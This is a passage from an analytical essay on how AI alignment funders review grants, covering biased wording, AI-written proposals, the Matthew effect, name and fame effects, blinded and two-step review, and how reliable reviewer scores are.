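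Kolev and colleagues examined the words in proposals' titles and descriptions. They called a word narrow if it appeared much more often in some research topics than in others, and broad if it appeared about equally often in all of them. Women used more narrow words and fewer broad ones than men did, and reviewers gave higher scores to proposals with broad words. After adjusting for the wording, Kolev and colleagues no longer found a significant difference between women's and men's scores.

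The features of the text that predicted high scores did not predict better work afterwards. This weakens one possible explanation, that broad words described broader projects and reviewers were responding to substance. Women who won grants also increased their scientific output more than men who won them, as we would expect under the outcome test if reviewers had held women to a higher standard. Publications and later grants are rough measures of research merit, so they could have missed a modest benefit from broad projects.

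Alignment funders may make the same mistake, particularly when they judge short forms, and hiding applicants' names would not help. An applicant with 500 words can promise to make AI systems transparent, or to check whether one method finds three known features in a small model. The first promise is easier for a reviewer from another specialty to appreciate, but the second gives much more detail about what the applicant will do.

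### Application forms and grand narratives

Some application forms directly encourage broad claims. In *Grant applications and grand narratives*, Elizabeth (2023) complains that the Lightspeed grant programme and the Long-Term Future Fund, the predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund, asked applicants what impact their project would have on the world. SFF asked for the organisation's plan to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

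She usually applies for narrow projects, such as giving nutrition tests to vegans in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. She thinks this project was more likely to succeed than vague research on alignment strategy, but it felt "small and sad" next to the question, and she was tempted to claim more than she believed. When she applied to review research on stimulants, she found herself adding a plan to develop a self-testing protocol, though she had no wish to develop one.

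Elizabeth argues that such questions favour people who don't mind lying and discourage those who underrate their work. They also favour applicants who are familiar with the funder. She once won a grant by saying that her project would improve how people in EA reason, without explaining why that mattered. She felt safe leaving that out only because she knew how the judges thought and Lightspeed had promised to ask if anything was unclear.

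Grantmakers disagreed about this in the comments. Stuart Buck, formerly of the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, agreed with her and said such questions select for people who are good at bullshitting. calebp, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, thought most applicants read the question as a plain request for expected consequences. The answers calebp saw rarely sounded like grand narratives, and nobody had raised the problem in feedback. But people put off by the form don't send in answers or feedback, so a grantmaker would have trouble noticing them.

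Seth Herd, whose research has mostly been funded by the US government, defended asking applicants about impact. He argued that every funder wants the most benefit for its money, so applicants will exaggerate no matter what the form says, and reviewers have to get good at spotting it. He said his government grants did not require applicants to carefully explain the consequences of their work, so they competed instead on knowing the agency and its likely reviewers. He thought this created a clique that funded whatever sounded like good work to people already doing similar work.

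Herd makes a good case for asking about impact, but funders can ask in a way that encourages less exaggeration. Elizabeth suggests dropping the words "on the world", letting applicants stop at an intermediate goal such as making safety researchers more productive, and asking for several possible outcomes, from disappointing to extraordinary. Describing a range of outcomes lets applicants include a large hope without presenting it as likely, and it gives the funder something to check later. These are one applicant's experiences and ideas, but a funder could test them by randomly assigning applicants one of two versions of the form and comparing the claims they make.

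In a comment on *Grant applications and grand narratives* on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested using ChatGPT, as he had done to write mission-statement prose for a database website because he found this harder than building the site. Elizabeth called this risky for grant applications, because "GPT is designed to create the appearance of models where none exists". By models she meant an applicant's understanding of how the project would work. The commenter replied that he had researched the topic for nearly a year and used ChatGPT only for style. A reviewer who saw only the finished text might be unable to tell whether the AI had supplied just the style or the vision too.

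### When AI makes good prose cheap

Before AI could write fluently, a polished proposal was at least a sign of effort, and people with little chance of winning had reason not to spend weeks on one. An applicant gains from applying if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is what the grant is worth to them and *c* is the cost of writing the proposal. Suppose a grant is worth $50,000 to the applicant. If a proposal takes $5,000 worth of time, applying makes sense only with at least a 10% chance of winning. If AI cuts the cost to $500, a 1% chance is enough. The funder then receives more proposals, many of them weaker, and can no longer identify the weak ones by their clumsy writing.

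The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 grants to early-career scientists, up from 4,807 a year earlier, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*. With at most 373 grants available, the success rate will fall from 8.8% to about 4.8%. But the council also opened the competition to anyone within ten years of a PhD, when previously applicants had to be between two and seven years past it. The totals don't show how much of the increase comes from AI.

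Researchers are also studying whether AI-assisted proposals do better. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals, including rejected ones, from two large American universities. They had an AI model rewrite abstracts from 2021, when few people used such tools, and compared its word choices with those in the originals to estimate the share of AI-modified sentences in later abstracts. Most abstracts from 2023 onwards fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and the other with roughly 10–15% of sentences modified.

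They then compared proposals by the same investigator, so that differences in talent would not distort the result. At NIH, proposals at the 75th percentile of AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those at the 25th. At NSF, they found no clear link between AI use and funding.

Readability doesn't seem to explain the NIH result, since abstracts with more AI use were harder to read by a standard formula. They were also closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. Moving from low to high AI use lowered a funded project's distinctiveness rank by about 5 percentile points at NSF and about 4 at NIH. Rewriting old abstracts with AI barely changed their distinctiveness, which suggests that the projects themselves had become more conventional. NIH reviewers may have favored these proposals more for their familiar content than for their prose.

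The study can't show that AI use caused any of this. Investigators may use AI to write proposals for their safer projects and write the unusual ones themselves. Funded NIH projects with high AI use produced about 5% more papers, but there was no clear increase in highly cited ones. The extra papers may also reflect faster writing, since someone who uses AI for proposals probably uses it for papers too.

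For alignment funders, the loss of distinctiveness may matter more than the extra polish. A young field needs some projects that differ from those already funded. If AI tools steer applicants towards what a funder has supported before, the funder may receive more competent proposals but fewer new ideas.

### Caps and bans

Some funders have responded by limiting how many applications a person can submit. NIH (2025) said that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since September 2025, it has accepted at most six per investigator per calendar year. It also refuses to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas. If it detects this after making an award, it may stop the grant and refer the case for a misconduct investigation.

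The cap stops extreme cases, but NIH expects it to affect relatively few people. It wouldn't stop a thousand new applicants from each sending one proposal. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or alongside journal publication, introduced a similar limit. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it announced that each submitter could post two papers a month from 1 October, after monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,152 submissions in October, a record at the time. The number might have been higher without the cap.

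Bans on AI writing are harder to enforce because its traces keep changing. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) searched 221,425 funded abstracts for 68 words and phrases that AI models overuse. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 52% at NSF, 27% at NIH and 54% at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). It has recently fallen at NSF and UKRI, but Naser can't tell whether researchers are using AI less, newer models write differently, or people have learned to remove the telltale words. A funder that punishes applicants on this evidence would mostly catch careless AI users, along with some people who naturally write that way.

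NLnet (2026), a foundation that funds digital infrastructure, first allowed moderate, documented AI use, then banned AI-written proposals in October 2026, with an exception for accessibility needs. Its director of strategy, Michiel Leenaars, described an "avalanche" of immature and irrelevant proposals, and said that those involving AI were generally of much lower quality. This seems to conflict with the NIH result, but the studies of American grants compared established researchers with themselves, whereas the change at NLnet, which gave no figures, may have come from people who would not previously have applied.

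Funders can also use AI to cope with the volume of applications, though applicants may not accept it. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had eliminated half the applications to a cybersecurity programme before any person read them. The magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that, after a backlash, the funder, CRANE, promised to reassess them all.

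Reviewers who stop trusting prose will probably give more weight to things that are harder to produce, such as existing data, early results and established partners. This makes empty promises less useful, but it also favours people who already have money. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a study of a widely used English-language news system, backed by data and preliminary results, with a study of AI-driven news in a language few people speak, which has neither. A panel could reasonably call the first more feasible, but if panels always choose on that basis, the smaller language will remain poorly studied because nobody studied it before. New approaches to alignment can face the same difficulty, especially when no well-known laboratory vouches for the applicant.

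## How much does an applicant's name count, and does hiding it help?

Reviewers usually see the applicant's name as well as the prose, and they may associate it with a track record, fame or personal acquaintance. The track record might include an experiment that other researchers have since repeated. Fame partly reflects that record but also comes from prizes, a prominent supervisor or a well-known employer. In a small field, the reviewer may also have worked with the applicant or heard about them from a friend.

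A funder should want judges to consider an applicant's track record, since people who have done good research before are more likely to do it again. Fame adds little once a judge has examined that record, and it can mislead a judge who hasn't. A judge who has worked with the applicant may know that they abandon projects halfway, which wouldn't appear on an application form, but may also want to help a friend.

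### Do early winners keep winning?

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. He called this the *Matthew effect*, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. The effect is hard to demonstrate because scientists who succeed early may simply be better.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used data from a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 grants to recent PhDs. The programme funds applicants strictly in order of their scores. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff had almost identical scores, so which of them won was close to chance. Excluding the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers over the next eight years, a difference of about €180,000. They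 were also more likely to have become full professors by 2018 (28% against 19%).

Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the programme's mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Overall, 10% of the losers and 26% of the winners won one, so the success rate among those who applied was about 25% for the losers and 44% for the winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at their own rate, about 15% would have won, narrowing the 16-point gap by 5 points. If the winners had applied as rarely as the losers, about 18% would have won, narrowing it by 8 points. The difference in application rates therefore explains roughly 30% to 50% of the gap, assuming that those who didn't apply were as good as those who did.

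The remainder could come from reviewers who favour past winners. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant had raised the winners' publications or citations, so better research probably doesn't explain the remainder. But they acknowledge that the money may have given winners time to write a better second proposal.

A much larger study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, casts doubt on the idea that reviewers are responsible. A team led by Vincent Traag of Leiden University analysed more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Among applicants close to the funding line, 20% of those who won an early grant won a later one, compared with 18% of those who lost, a far smaller gap than the Dutch one. In *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true*, the Research on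 Research Institute, which ran the project, attributes the effect mostly to past winners applying more often, and not to favouritism by reviewers. However, the comparison is less clean because most of the programmes had no strict cutoff, so the team had to estimate one, and because it could not see whether people who lost at one funder later won at another.

In Britain, too, winning an early-career medical grant led to more research income later. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) found no other overall difference in academic output between winners and losers, although women who won improved their citations more than women who lost.

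An early grant therefore seems to bring later money, but the evidence that reviewers reward past winners merely for having won is weak. Alignment funders may lose more from rejected applicants giving up than from reviewers favoring past winners. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that near-winners don't conclude they have no chance. The Alignment Project would have needed weeks to write comments for everyone it rejected at its first stage, but almost no time to add a line such as "top quarter of rejected applications".

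### The same paper under different names

The best way to isolate the effect of fame is to change the name on a paper and keep the work the same. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, did this with a finance paper by two of their own team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had 54,000 citations. Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither.

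| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 23% | 19% | 59% |
| No name | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65% | 25% | 10% |

These recommendations come from 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the names could not have influenced who agreed to review. Reviewers rejected the paper about 26 percentage points less often when it carried the laureate's name than when it was anonymous, and 17 points more often when it carried the novice's. Those who saw the laureate's name also thought the information was newer and the conclusions were better supported by the data.

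Huber and colleagues think Smith's fame explains this better than personal acquaintance does. Few reviewers would have known him personally, and they could not win his favour because he would never learn who they were. They probably knew his earlier work and assumed this paper was good too. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, in which a good general impression raises a judge's ratings of specific qualities.

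If a laureate's papers usually hold up, the name is some evidence that the next one will. The name should matter much less to a reviewer who can read the full text and check whether the data support the conclusions, but the experiment can't show how much less. It used one paper whose true quality nobody knows, so the reviewers who saw Smith's name may have judged it more accurately than the others. The contrast in prominence was also more extreme than alignment funders would usually see, since very few of their applicants have a Nobel prize.

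Inoua, the novice, was at less of a disadvantage when the invitation itself gave his name. Reviewers who accepted that invitation judged the paper less harshly, and their recommendations did not differ clearly from those of the anonymous group. People who choose to review an unknown person's work may view it more favourably than reviewers who are assigned it.

Fame had a smaller effect on how scientists treat papers already in print. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) studied biomedical researchers appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity. The post is prestigious and comes with a large budget, so they looked only at papers published before the appointment, which the money could not have improved. They matched each paper with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not the appointment.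 The two papers came from the same journal and year, and their citations had followed almost the same path.

If fame changed nothing, the two papers should have kept collecting citations at the same rate. Overall, the appointed investigators' papers gained only slightly. The clearest gain was for papers from the year before the appointment, which collected about 24 more citations over the next ten years than the comparison papers, which averaged 68 in total. Grant reports in *The HHMI Bump* that the published version of the study, which covered 424 investigators, found a smaller gain of 12% for such papers.

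Azoulay and colleagues found a larger effect for papers in new areas of science, papers that drew on several fields and papers in less prominent journals. We would expect this if readers rely on a name when they can't easily judge the work. Alignment is a new area that draws on several fields, and a proposal is harder to judge than a finished paper because it has no results to check. Names may therefore count for more in alignment funding than they did in the study, but that is an inference from citations of biomedical papers, not from grant decisions.

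### Trials of blinded review

If names distort judgment, a funder can try *blinded review*, in which judges are not told who the applicant is. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin tested this on 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference (*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, 2017). Two reviewers of each paper could see who wrote it and two could not, though a few papers had only three reviewers.

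Reviewers who could see the authors were more likely to recommend papers with a famous author, defined as someone with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference. The odds of a recommendation were 1.63 times as high as the paper's blind scores would predict. They were 1.58 times as high for papers with an author at a top-50 university and 2.10 times as high for papers with an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook.

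Suppose a paper would have a 25% chance of a positive review from someone who didn't know who wrote it, which is odds of 1 to 3. A famous author would raise the odds to 1.63 to 3, a 35% chance. An author at one of the four companies would raise the chance to 41%, and a famous author at one of those companies would raise it to 53%.

Some of this difference arose before reviewers started reading. Before the conference assigned papers, reviewers said which ones they wanted. Those who could see names asked for about a fifth fewer papers and favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some probably ended up with papers by people whose work they already liked. This is another reason for funders to hide names before evaluators choose what to read, since SFF's evaluators also begin by skimming a long list.

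Other trials have given less consistent results. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment at the *American Economic Review* with 1,498 papers, in which authors at the best and worst institutions did about equally well whether or not reviewers could see who they were. Authors at middling institutions did better when reviewers could see. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* (2021) reports its result in its title. The size of the effect apparently depends a good deal on the field and on which names reviewers see.

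All of these tests used papers or abstracts. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on grant applications. NIH paid for it to find out whether hiding identity would narrow the gap in scores between Black and white scientists. The team took 1,200 real applications, 400 from Black scientists and 800 from white ones, and removed names, institutions and other clues to identity. Six new reviewers scored each application, three using the original version and three using the redacted one.

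The scale ran from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The table gives the average scores.

| Applicants | Original | Redacted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black scientists | 4.13 | 4.17 | 0.04 worse (could be chance) |
| White scientists, matched to the Black applicants | 3.89 | 4.05 | 0.16 worse |
| White scientists, chosen at random | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.25 worse |

Redaction roughly halved the gap, entirely by making white scientists' scores worse. That could still help Black applicants, because funders choose by rank. But the result is tentative, because the difference between the two groups' changes was not statistically significant in the preregistered main analysis, only in a secondary analysis using the randomly chosen white applicants.

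Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Redaction may have removed a halo that had been helping well-connected applicants, who are disproportionately white. Or it may have damaged good applications that were written for readers who would know the applicant's identity. For example, a leader in some technique might have relied on their name instead of explaining the method, so the redacted version would seem to have a gap. Blinding would make review permanently fairer under the first explanation, but under the second, the effect would disappear once applicants learned to write for anonymous review. A funder could test this by running blinded rounds for several years and checking whether the difference lasts.

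Redacting each application also took staff 2 to 8 hours, plus another 2 to 4 for checking. Reviewers still correctly named the applicant or research group in 22% of reviews. They guessed wrong in 6% and did not guess in the rest, so their guesses were right almost four times out of five.

### What blinded reviewers can't see

Hiding the name also hides the track record, which may be the best evidence a funder has. *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation*, a study of French grant review, reports that applicants often suggested masking their identities, but notes that feasibility can be hard to judge without knowing who will do the work. For example, a plan to train and test a dozen language models is more believable from a team that has done it before.

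Suppose two proposals look equally good, but one comes from a team whose past work suggests a 30% chance of an important result and the other from a team with a 10% chance (both numbers are invented). A funder who can see the teams' records picks the first, while one who can't has to choose at random, with an average chance of 20%. Hiding the names therefore reduces the expected results by a third, with no benefit unless the names would have distorted the funder's judgment in other decisions.

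*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) makes a related concession about the Matthew effect: some concentration of money is reasonable because researchers differ in quality, but it becomes a problem when past funding amplifies those differences.

Double counting is one way this can happen. Let *I* be the score a reviewer would give the idea alone and *T* the score for the applicant's track record. Suppose the funder wants to rank proposals by 0.7*I* + 0.3*T*. If the reviewer knows the record while scoring the idea, a halo effect of strength *h* may change the idea's score from *I* to *I* + *hT*. The total is then 0.7*I* + (0.3 + 0.7*h*)*T*. With *h* = 0.3, the weight on the record rises from 0.3 to 0.51, even though everyone followed the funder's formula. The funder could avoid this by having the reviewer score the idea before seeing the record.

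How much useful information blinding removes also depends on what the grant is for. An anonymous description of a particular experiment contains most of what a reviewer needs. But if the grant would pay for someone to spend a year learning the field, a blind reviewer would have almost nothing to judge, because the decision depends mainly on who the applicant is.

### References and acquaintance in a small field

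Alignment funders appear to rely heavily on their view of the applicant. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), Linch, then a part-time manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, writes that once a project is in scope and under serious consideration, most rejections happen because of the applicant. The manager may doubt the applicant's general competence or think them a poor fit for the project. Linch also acknowledges that the managers may have vetted the applicant badly.

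Another manager at the fund gave a more specific reason for rejecting some projects. They would be good only if carried out exceptionally well, the applicant had no track record in the area, and none of the references was someone whose judgment the manager trusted. This is a sensible reason to hesitate. But although references are meant to be evidence of ability, a newcomer can provide a trusted one only by knowing someone the manager also knows, or at least knows of.

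The fund was open to newcomers. The same manager did not expect people entering AI safety to have a record in it, and thought that paying capable people to try the field was among the best uses of money. For an applicant with a PhD in physics, for example, the manager would look at how impressive their work was within physics, what their references said and whether the proposal showed an understanding of the topic. A conversation with the applicant also counted for a lot, which could again favor lively speakers.

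The field is small enough for such personal knowledge to cover much of it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman tells new grantmakers that most great ideas will come from their network. He also warns of the *winner's curse*, the risk that other funders passed on a project because they knew something bad about it, and says a new funder should ask them.

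That advice protects a funder from a charming applicant with a poor history, but it can also hurt an unknown applicant. Other funders may have rejected the project after skimming the proposal for twenty seconds, or may never have received it. If five grantmakers all consult the same respected researcher, one person's doubt can look like five separate rejections. A funder who asks around should find out whether each person read the proposal or is repeating what they heard.

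Judges may favour people like themselves even without a personal tie. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) reports that reviewers give more positive decisions to authors who share their gender, country or scientific lineage, such as a common supervisor. These associations may not reflect favouritism, since a reviewer from the same school of thought may understand the work better. Alignment researchers disagree about which approaches have any chance of working, so it would be difficult to tell whether a positive review came from understanding the work or from loyalty to the approach.

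The usual safeguard is to require judges with a conflict of interest to step aside. Linch at first withdrew from decisions over even small conflicts, but came to think this was a mistake, because the people with the most ties to an applicant often know the most about the work. By 2022 Linch would definitely withdraw over a romantic relationship, very likely over shared employment or housing, and probably over a close friendship. For weaker ties, Linch would disclose the connection and still take part. Linch also tried to avoid becoming too friendly with grantees.

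These rules make sense for strong ties, but weaker ties can add up when most applicants know someone on the panel and a few know nobody. A funder could take away the vote of a panel member who knows the applicant, but still ask them to write down what they have seen the applicant do. Someone without the tie would then decide what that evidence is worth. For applicants with no trusted reference, the funder could pay an independent researcher to read one piece of their past work, in any field, and answer the same questions. An hour or two of reading costs little compared with a £50,000 grant, the smallest that the Alignment Project offered.

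Reviewers of blinded proposals would identify applicants more often in alignment than at NIH, whose test drew on a pool of more than 19,000 reviewers. A proposal that extends an unusual research agenda, or cites the applicant's own unpublished code, may reveal who wrote it. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier papers. Reviewers will also tend to recognise established applicants first.

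Even so, newcomers could benefit from imperfect blinding. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a proposal can't tell whether it comes from a beginner or from a senior researcher on a new topic. In the Nobel experiment, fewer reviewers rejected the paper when it carried no name than when it carried the novice's name. But hiding names doesn't stop word choice from affecting scores, as women's lower scores in the Gates Foundation's anonymous review showed. Newcomers may not yet know which words insiders expect.

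### Scoring the idea before revealing the person

A two-step review can keep most of the benefit of blinding while still taking the applicant's track record into account. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reviewers judge the science before they learn who the applicant is. In a fuller version, the reviewer scores the anonymous idea and software locks the score. The reviewer then sees who applied and may adjust the total, but must record the reason.

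Suppose a reviewer scores two anonymous proposals out of 10. The first proposes testing whether a method for detecting deception still works after a model is trained further. The reviewer likes its clear prediction and gives it an 8. The second proposes improving the monitoring of AI agents but is vague about what would count as improvement, so the reviewer gives it a 6. After both scores are locked, the reviewer learns that the first came from a physicist with no alignment papers and the second from a famous laboratory.

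The reviewer lowers the first score to 7 because the plan needs large training runs and the physicist has never managed one. They would like to give the laboratory 8, but the rules require a specific fact, and "strong group" isn't one. The laboratory has already built the test environment that the plan depends on, so the reviewer raises its score by one point, which leaves both proposals at 7. If the reviewer had known the names from the start, the laboratory might have won by 8 to 6, and the funder couldn't have told how much of that result came from the idea.

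The Alignment Project's short form would suit this design because its free text was separate from the profile link and the list of past outputs. AISI could withhold those two answers until reviewers had scored everything except the team's capacity to deliver. Feasibility is the locked score most likely to change once reviewers see them. Applicants would have to write the free text anonymously, as they do for the Villum Experiment in Denmark and the 1000 Ideas programme in Austria. This would avoid the hours of redaction that NIH needed.

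In the second step, the funder could also show reviewers the past work before the employer and citation count. Reviewers would often recognise the author, but they would at least be looking at research when they did. Staff should check for conflicts of interest before assigning proposals, because a reviewer can't declare a tie to someone whose name is hidden.

The conference experiment offers a little evidence on how reviewers behave after names are revealed. Once reviewing had finished, all reviewers could see the authors and discuss the papers. Those who had scored blind changed 41 scores, about 4%, and those who had known the names all along changed 32, a difference that could be chance. Learning the names did not lead to many revisions, but Tomkins and colleagues did not report whether the changes favoured famous authors, and reviewers did not have to reconsider their scores. More scores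 might change in a grant review that explicitly asks reviewers to adjust them.

Reviewers could then restore all of the bias in the second step by finding a respectable reason to raise every famous applicant's score, but the funder would at least have a record of it. After a few rounds, the funder could compare the average score change for well-known and unknown applicants, and read the reasons wherever the gap was large. Well-known applicants may have better track records, so a gap would be more suspicious if the reasons cited no specific facts. Reviewers could also make the opposite mistake and stick too closely to the first score when an applicant's track record should change their minds. The funder should also ask reviewers to guess who the applicant is before the reveal, because the locked scores mean less if reviewers usually guess correctly.

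A two-step review can't help people who never reach it, and most AI safety money goes to applicants funders found themselves. A programme officer who already has a grantee in mind could still send an outside researcher a one-page anonymous description of the project and ask for a score before making the offer. If the score were low, the officer would have to explain what the person's record adds that the plan does not show.

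## How reliable is peer review, and do more reviewers fix it?

Locking a reviewer's first score keeps the applicant's name from changing it, but another reviewer might have scored the same anonymous proposal very differently. The result would then depend heavily on who read it. A funder can reduce the role of chance by averaging more reviewers' scores, but averaging doesn't help when the same pitch has misled all of them.

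### How far two reviewers agree

The most discouraging evidence comes from a simulation of NIH review in which 43 experienced reviewers scored 25 real applications. UW–Madison, where most of the team worked, reported no agreement among reviewers of the same proposal. Elizabeth Pier, who led the analysis, and her colleagues estimated the reliability of a single score at zero, but each reviewer gave only about two scores, so the true figure could have been as high as 0.14. Reviewers also converted strengths and weaknesses into scores differently, so two people who listed the same number of faults could give quite different scores.

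In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used scores from 412 scientists on 48 applications for the R01, NIH's main grant for research projects. About 26 scientists scored each application. NIH had funded half of the applications at the first attempt and turned down the other half. The score for overall impact counts most towards funding. The average of three reviewers' overall impact scores had a reliability of 0.2, where 0 is pure chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers per application.

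Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, but even there the reliability of three reviewers' combined scores was only about 0.3. For a project's significance, a funder would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers can count an applicant's papers and grants, and so give similar scores whether or not the counts reveal much about the project. This could give an applicant's track record more influence than a funder intends. Even if the form weights all criteria equally, averaging partly cancels out reviewers' conflicting scores for significance, so the investigator scores do more to separate the applicants.

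### What discussion does to a panel

Many funders have reviewers meet to discuss applications before deciding what to fund. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) filmed four such meetings in the Wisconsin simulation for *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*. Each panel had 8 to 12 members and received cancer research applications from the same pool of 25. As at NIH, three reviewers read each application closely and scored it from 1 (best) to 9 before the meeting. The panel then discussed each application in the better-scoring half for about 15 minutes, and every member gave it a final score.

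Pier and colleagues measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

For numerical scores, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between two scores of the same application, and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores, whether or not they are of the same application. Alpha is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly, 0 when scores of the same application differ as much as any two scores do, and negative when they differ more. By convention, an alpha above 0.8 means the scores are reliable, and an alpha from 0.67 to 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions.

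| Scores | Alpha within a panel | Alpha between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before the meeting | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All panel members, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

The last column starts higher because it compares averages of three scores, which are less noisy than single scores. Discussion brought scores within each panel closer together but moved the panels' scores further apart. One application, given the pseudonym Amsel, had average scores of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3 from three panels before their meetings and 5.0, 2.6 and 2.1 after.

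The rules of the meeting produced some of the agreement. The three assigned reviewers announce their final scores aloud, and other members are expected to stay within that range or tell the panel they are going outside it. The 0.55 for assigned reviewers is therefore a better guide than the 0.67 to how far people changed their minds.

The recordings also show scores changing when no one had learned anything new about the research. Three reviewers of an application called Molloy had each announced a final score of 4. After the chair remarked that the concerns they had discussed were serious and that "four is a very high score", all three changed to 5. In another panel, Molloy ended with a 3, although the reviewers in both panels had started from an average of 3.0. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that scores changed more in panels where members spent more time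 challenging each other's scores, but four panels are too few to show much.

The panels were all discussing the same documents, so they should have moved closer to agreement with each other if discussion had mainly spread knowledge about the applications. They didn't, which suggests that members partly followed whoever argued well or had the most standing in the room. *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, a field experiment on how evaluators respond to each other's scores, kept evaluators anonymous to one another, since people may adopt an opinion because of its holder's status. In an ordinary meeting, a persuasive applicant may need to win over only one forceful reviewer, who then persuades the others.

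A more innocent explanation is that one panel may have had the only member who knew that a method had failed elsewhere, and the others were right to listen. The evidence that discussion makes scores less reliable is also thin, since only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion made the scores neither more reliable nor, apparently, less reliable. Discussion probably makes a panel look more certain than it should, without making another panel more likely to reach the same decisions. A funder who wants to know how divided the reviewers were should therefore keep the scores from before the meeting.

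### Repeating the whole decision

In 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published a study of 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, half of which NSF had funded and half declined. About four new reviewers scored each one. Harnad recounts in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (1985) that the new scores would have reversed a quarter of NSF's decisions, while coin tosses would have reversed half. The researchers concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on luck in the choice of reviewers.

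Harnad argued that the reversals only restated, in more alarming terms, the correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 between the two groups' average scores. The arithmetic supports him. If two bell-shaped sets of scores had a correlation of 0.63, about 28% of proposals would fall in the top half of one set and the bottom half of the other. He also noted that NSF's officers read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, and that scientists can disagree for good reasons.

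*Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4* (Garfield, 1993) quotes Jonathan Cole, who attributed much of the disagreement among reviewers to "rational grounds", such as the priority a reviewer gives to the subject. Reviewers in physics agreed with each other no more than reviewers in the social sciences did. But even when reviewers have good reasons to disagree, the decision depends just as much on who reviews the proposal.

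The machine learning conference NeurIPS, where some alignment research also appears, ran the same kind of test in 2014 and 2021, sending about a tenth of submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

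| Result | 2014 | 2021 | Random choice (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees reviewed | 166 | 882 | – |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | About 50% | 51% | 77% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% | 23% |

The committees did clearly better than chance, and some of their disagreements were over papers they had marked as borderline. Counting those as agreements lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. Even so, about half the list of accepted papers would have changed with different reviewers.

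The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would choose more arbitrarily. The Alignment Project was more selective than NeurIPS. It funded about 7% of its applications, while NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its papers.

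The 2021 experiment also provides a larger test of discussion. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.58 initially and 0.59 after reviewers had read the authors' replies and talked. Discussion therefore barely changed how much the committees agreed, whereas in Wisconsin it seemed to push committees apart.

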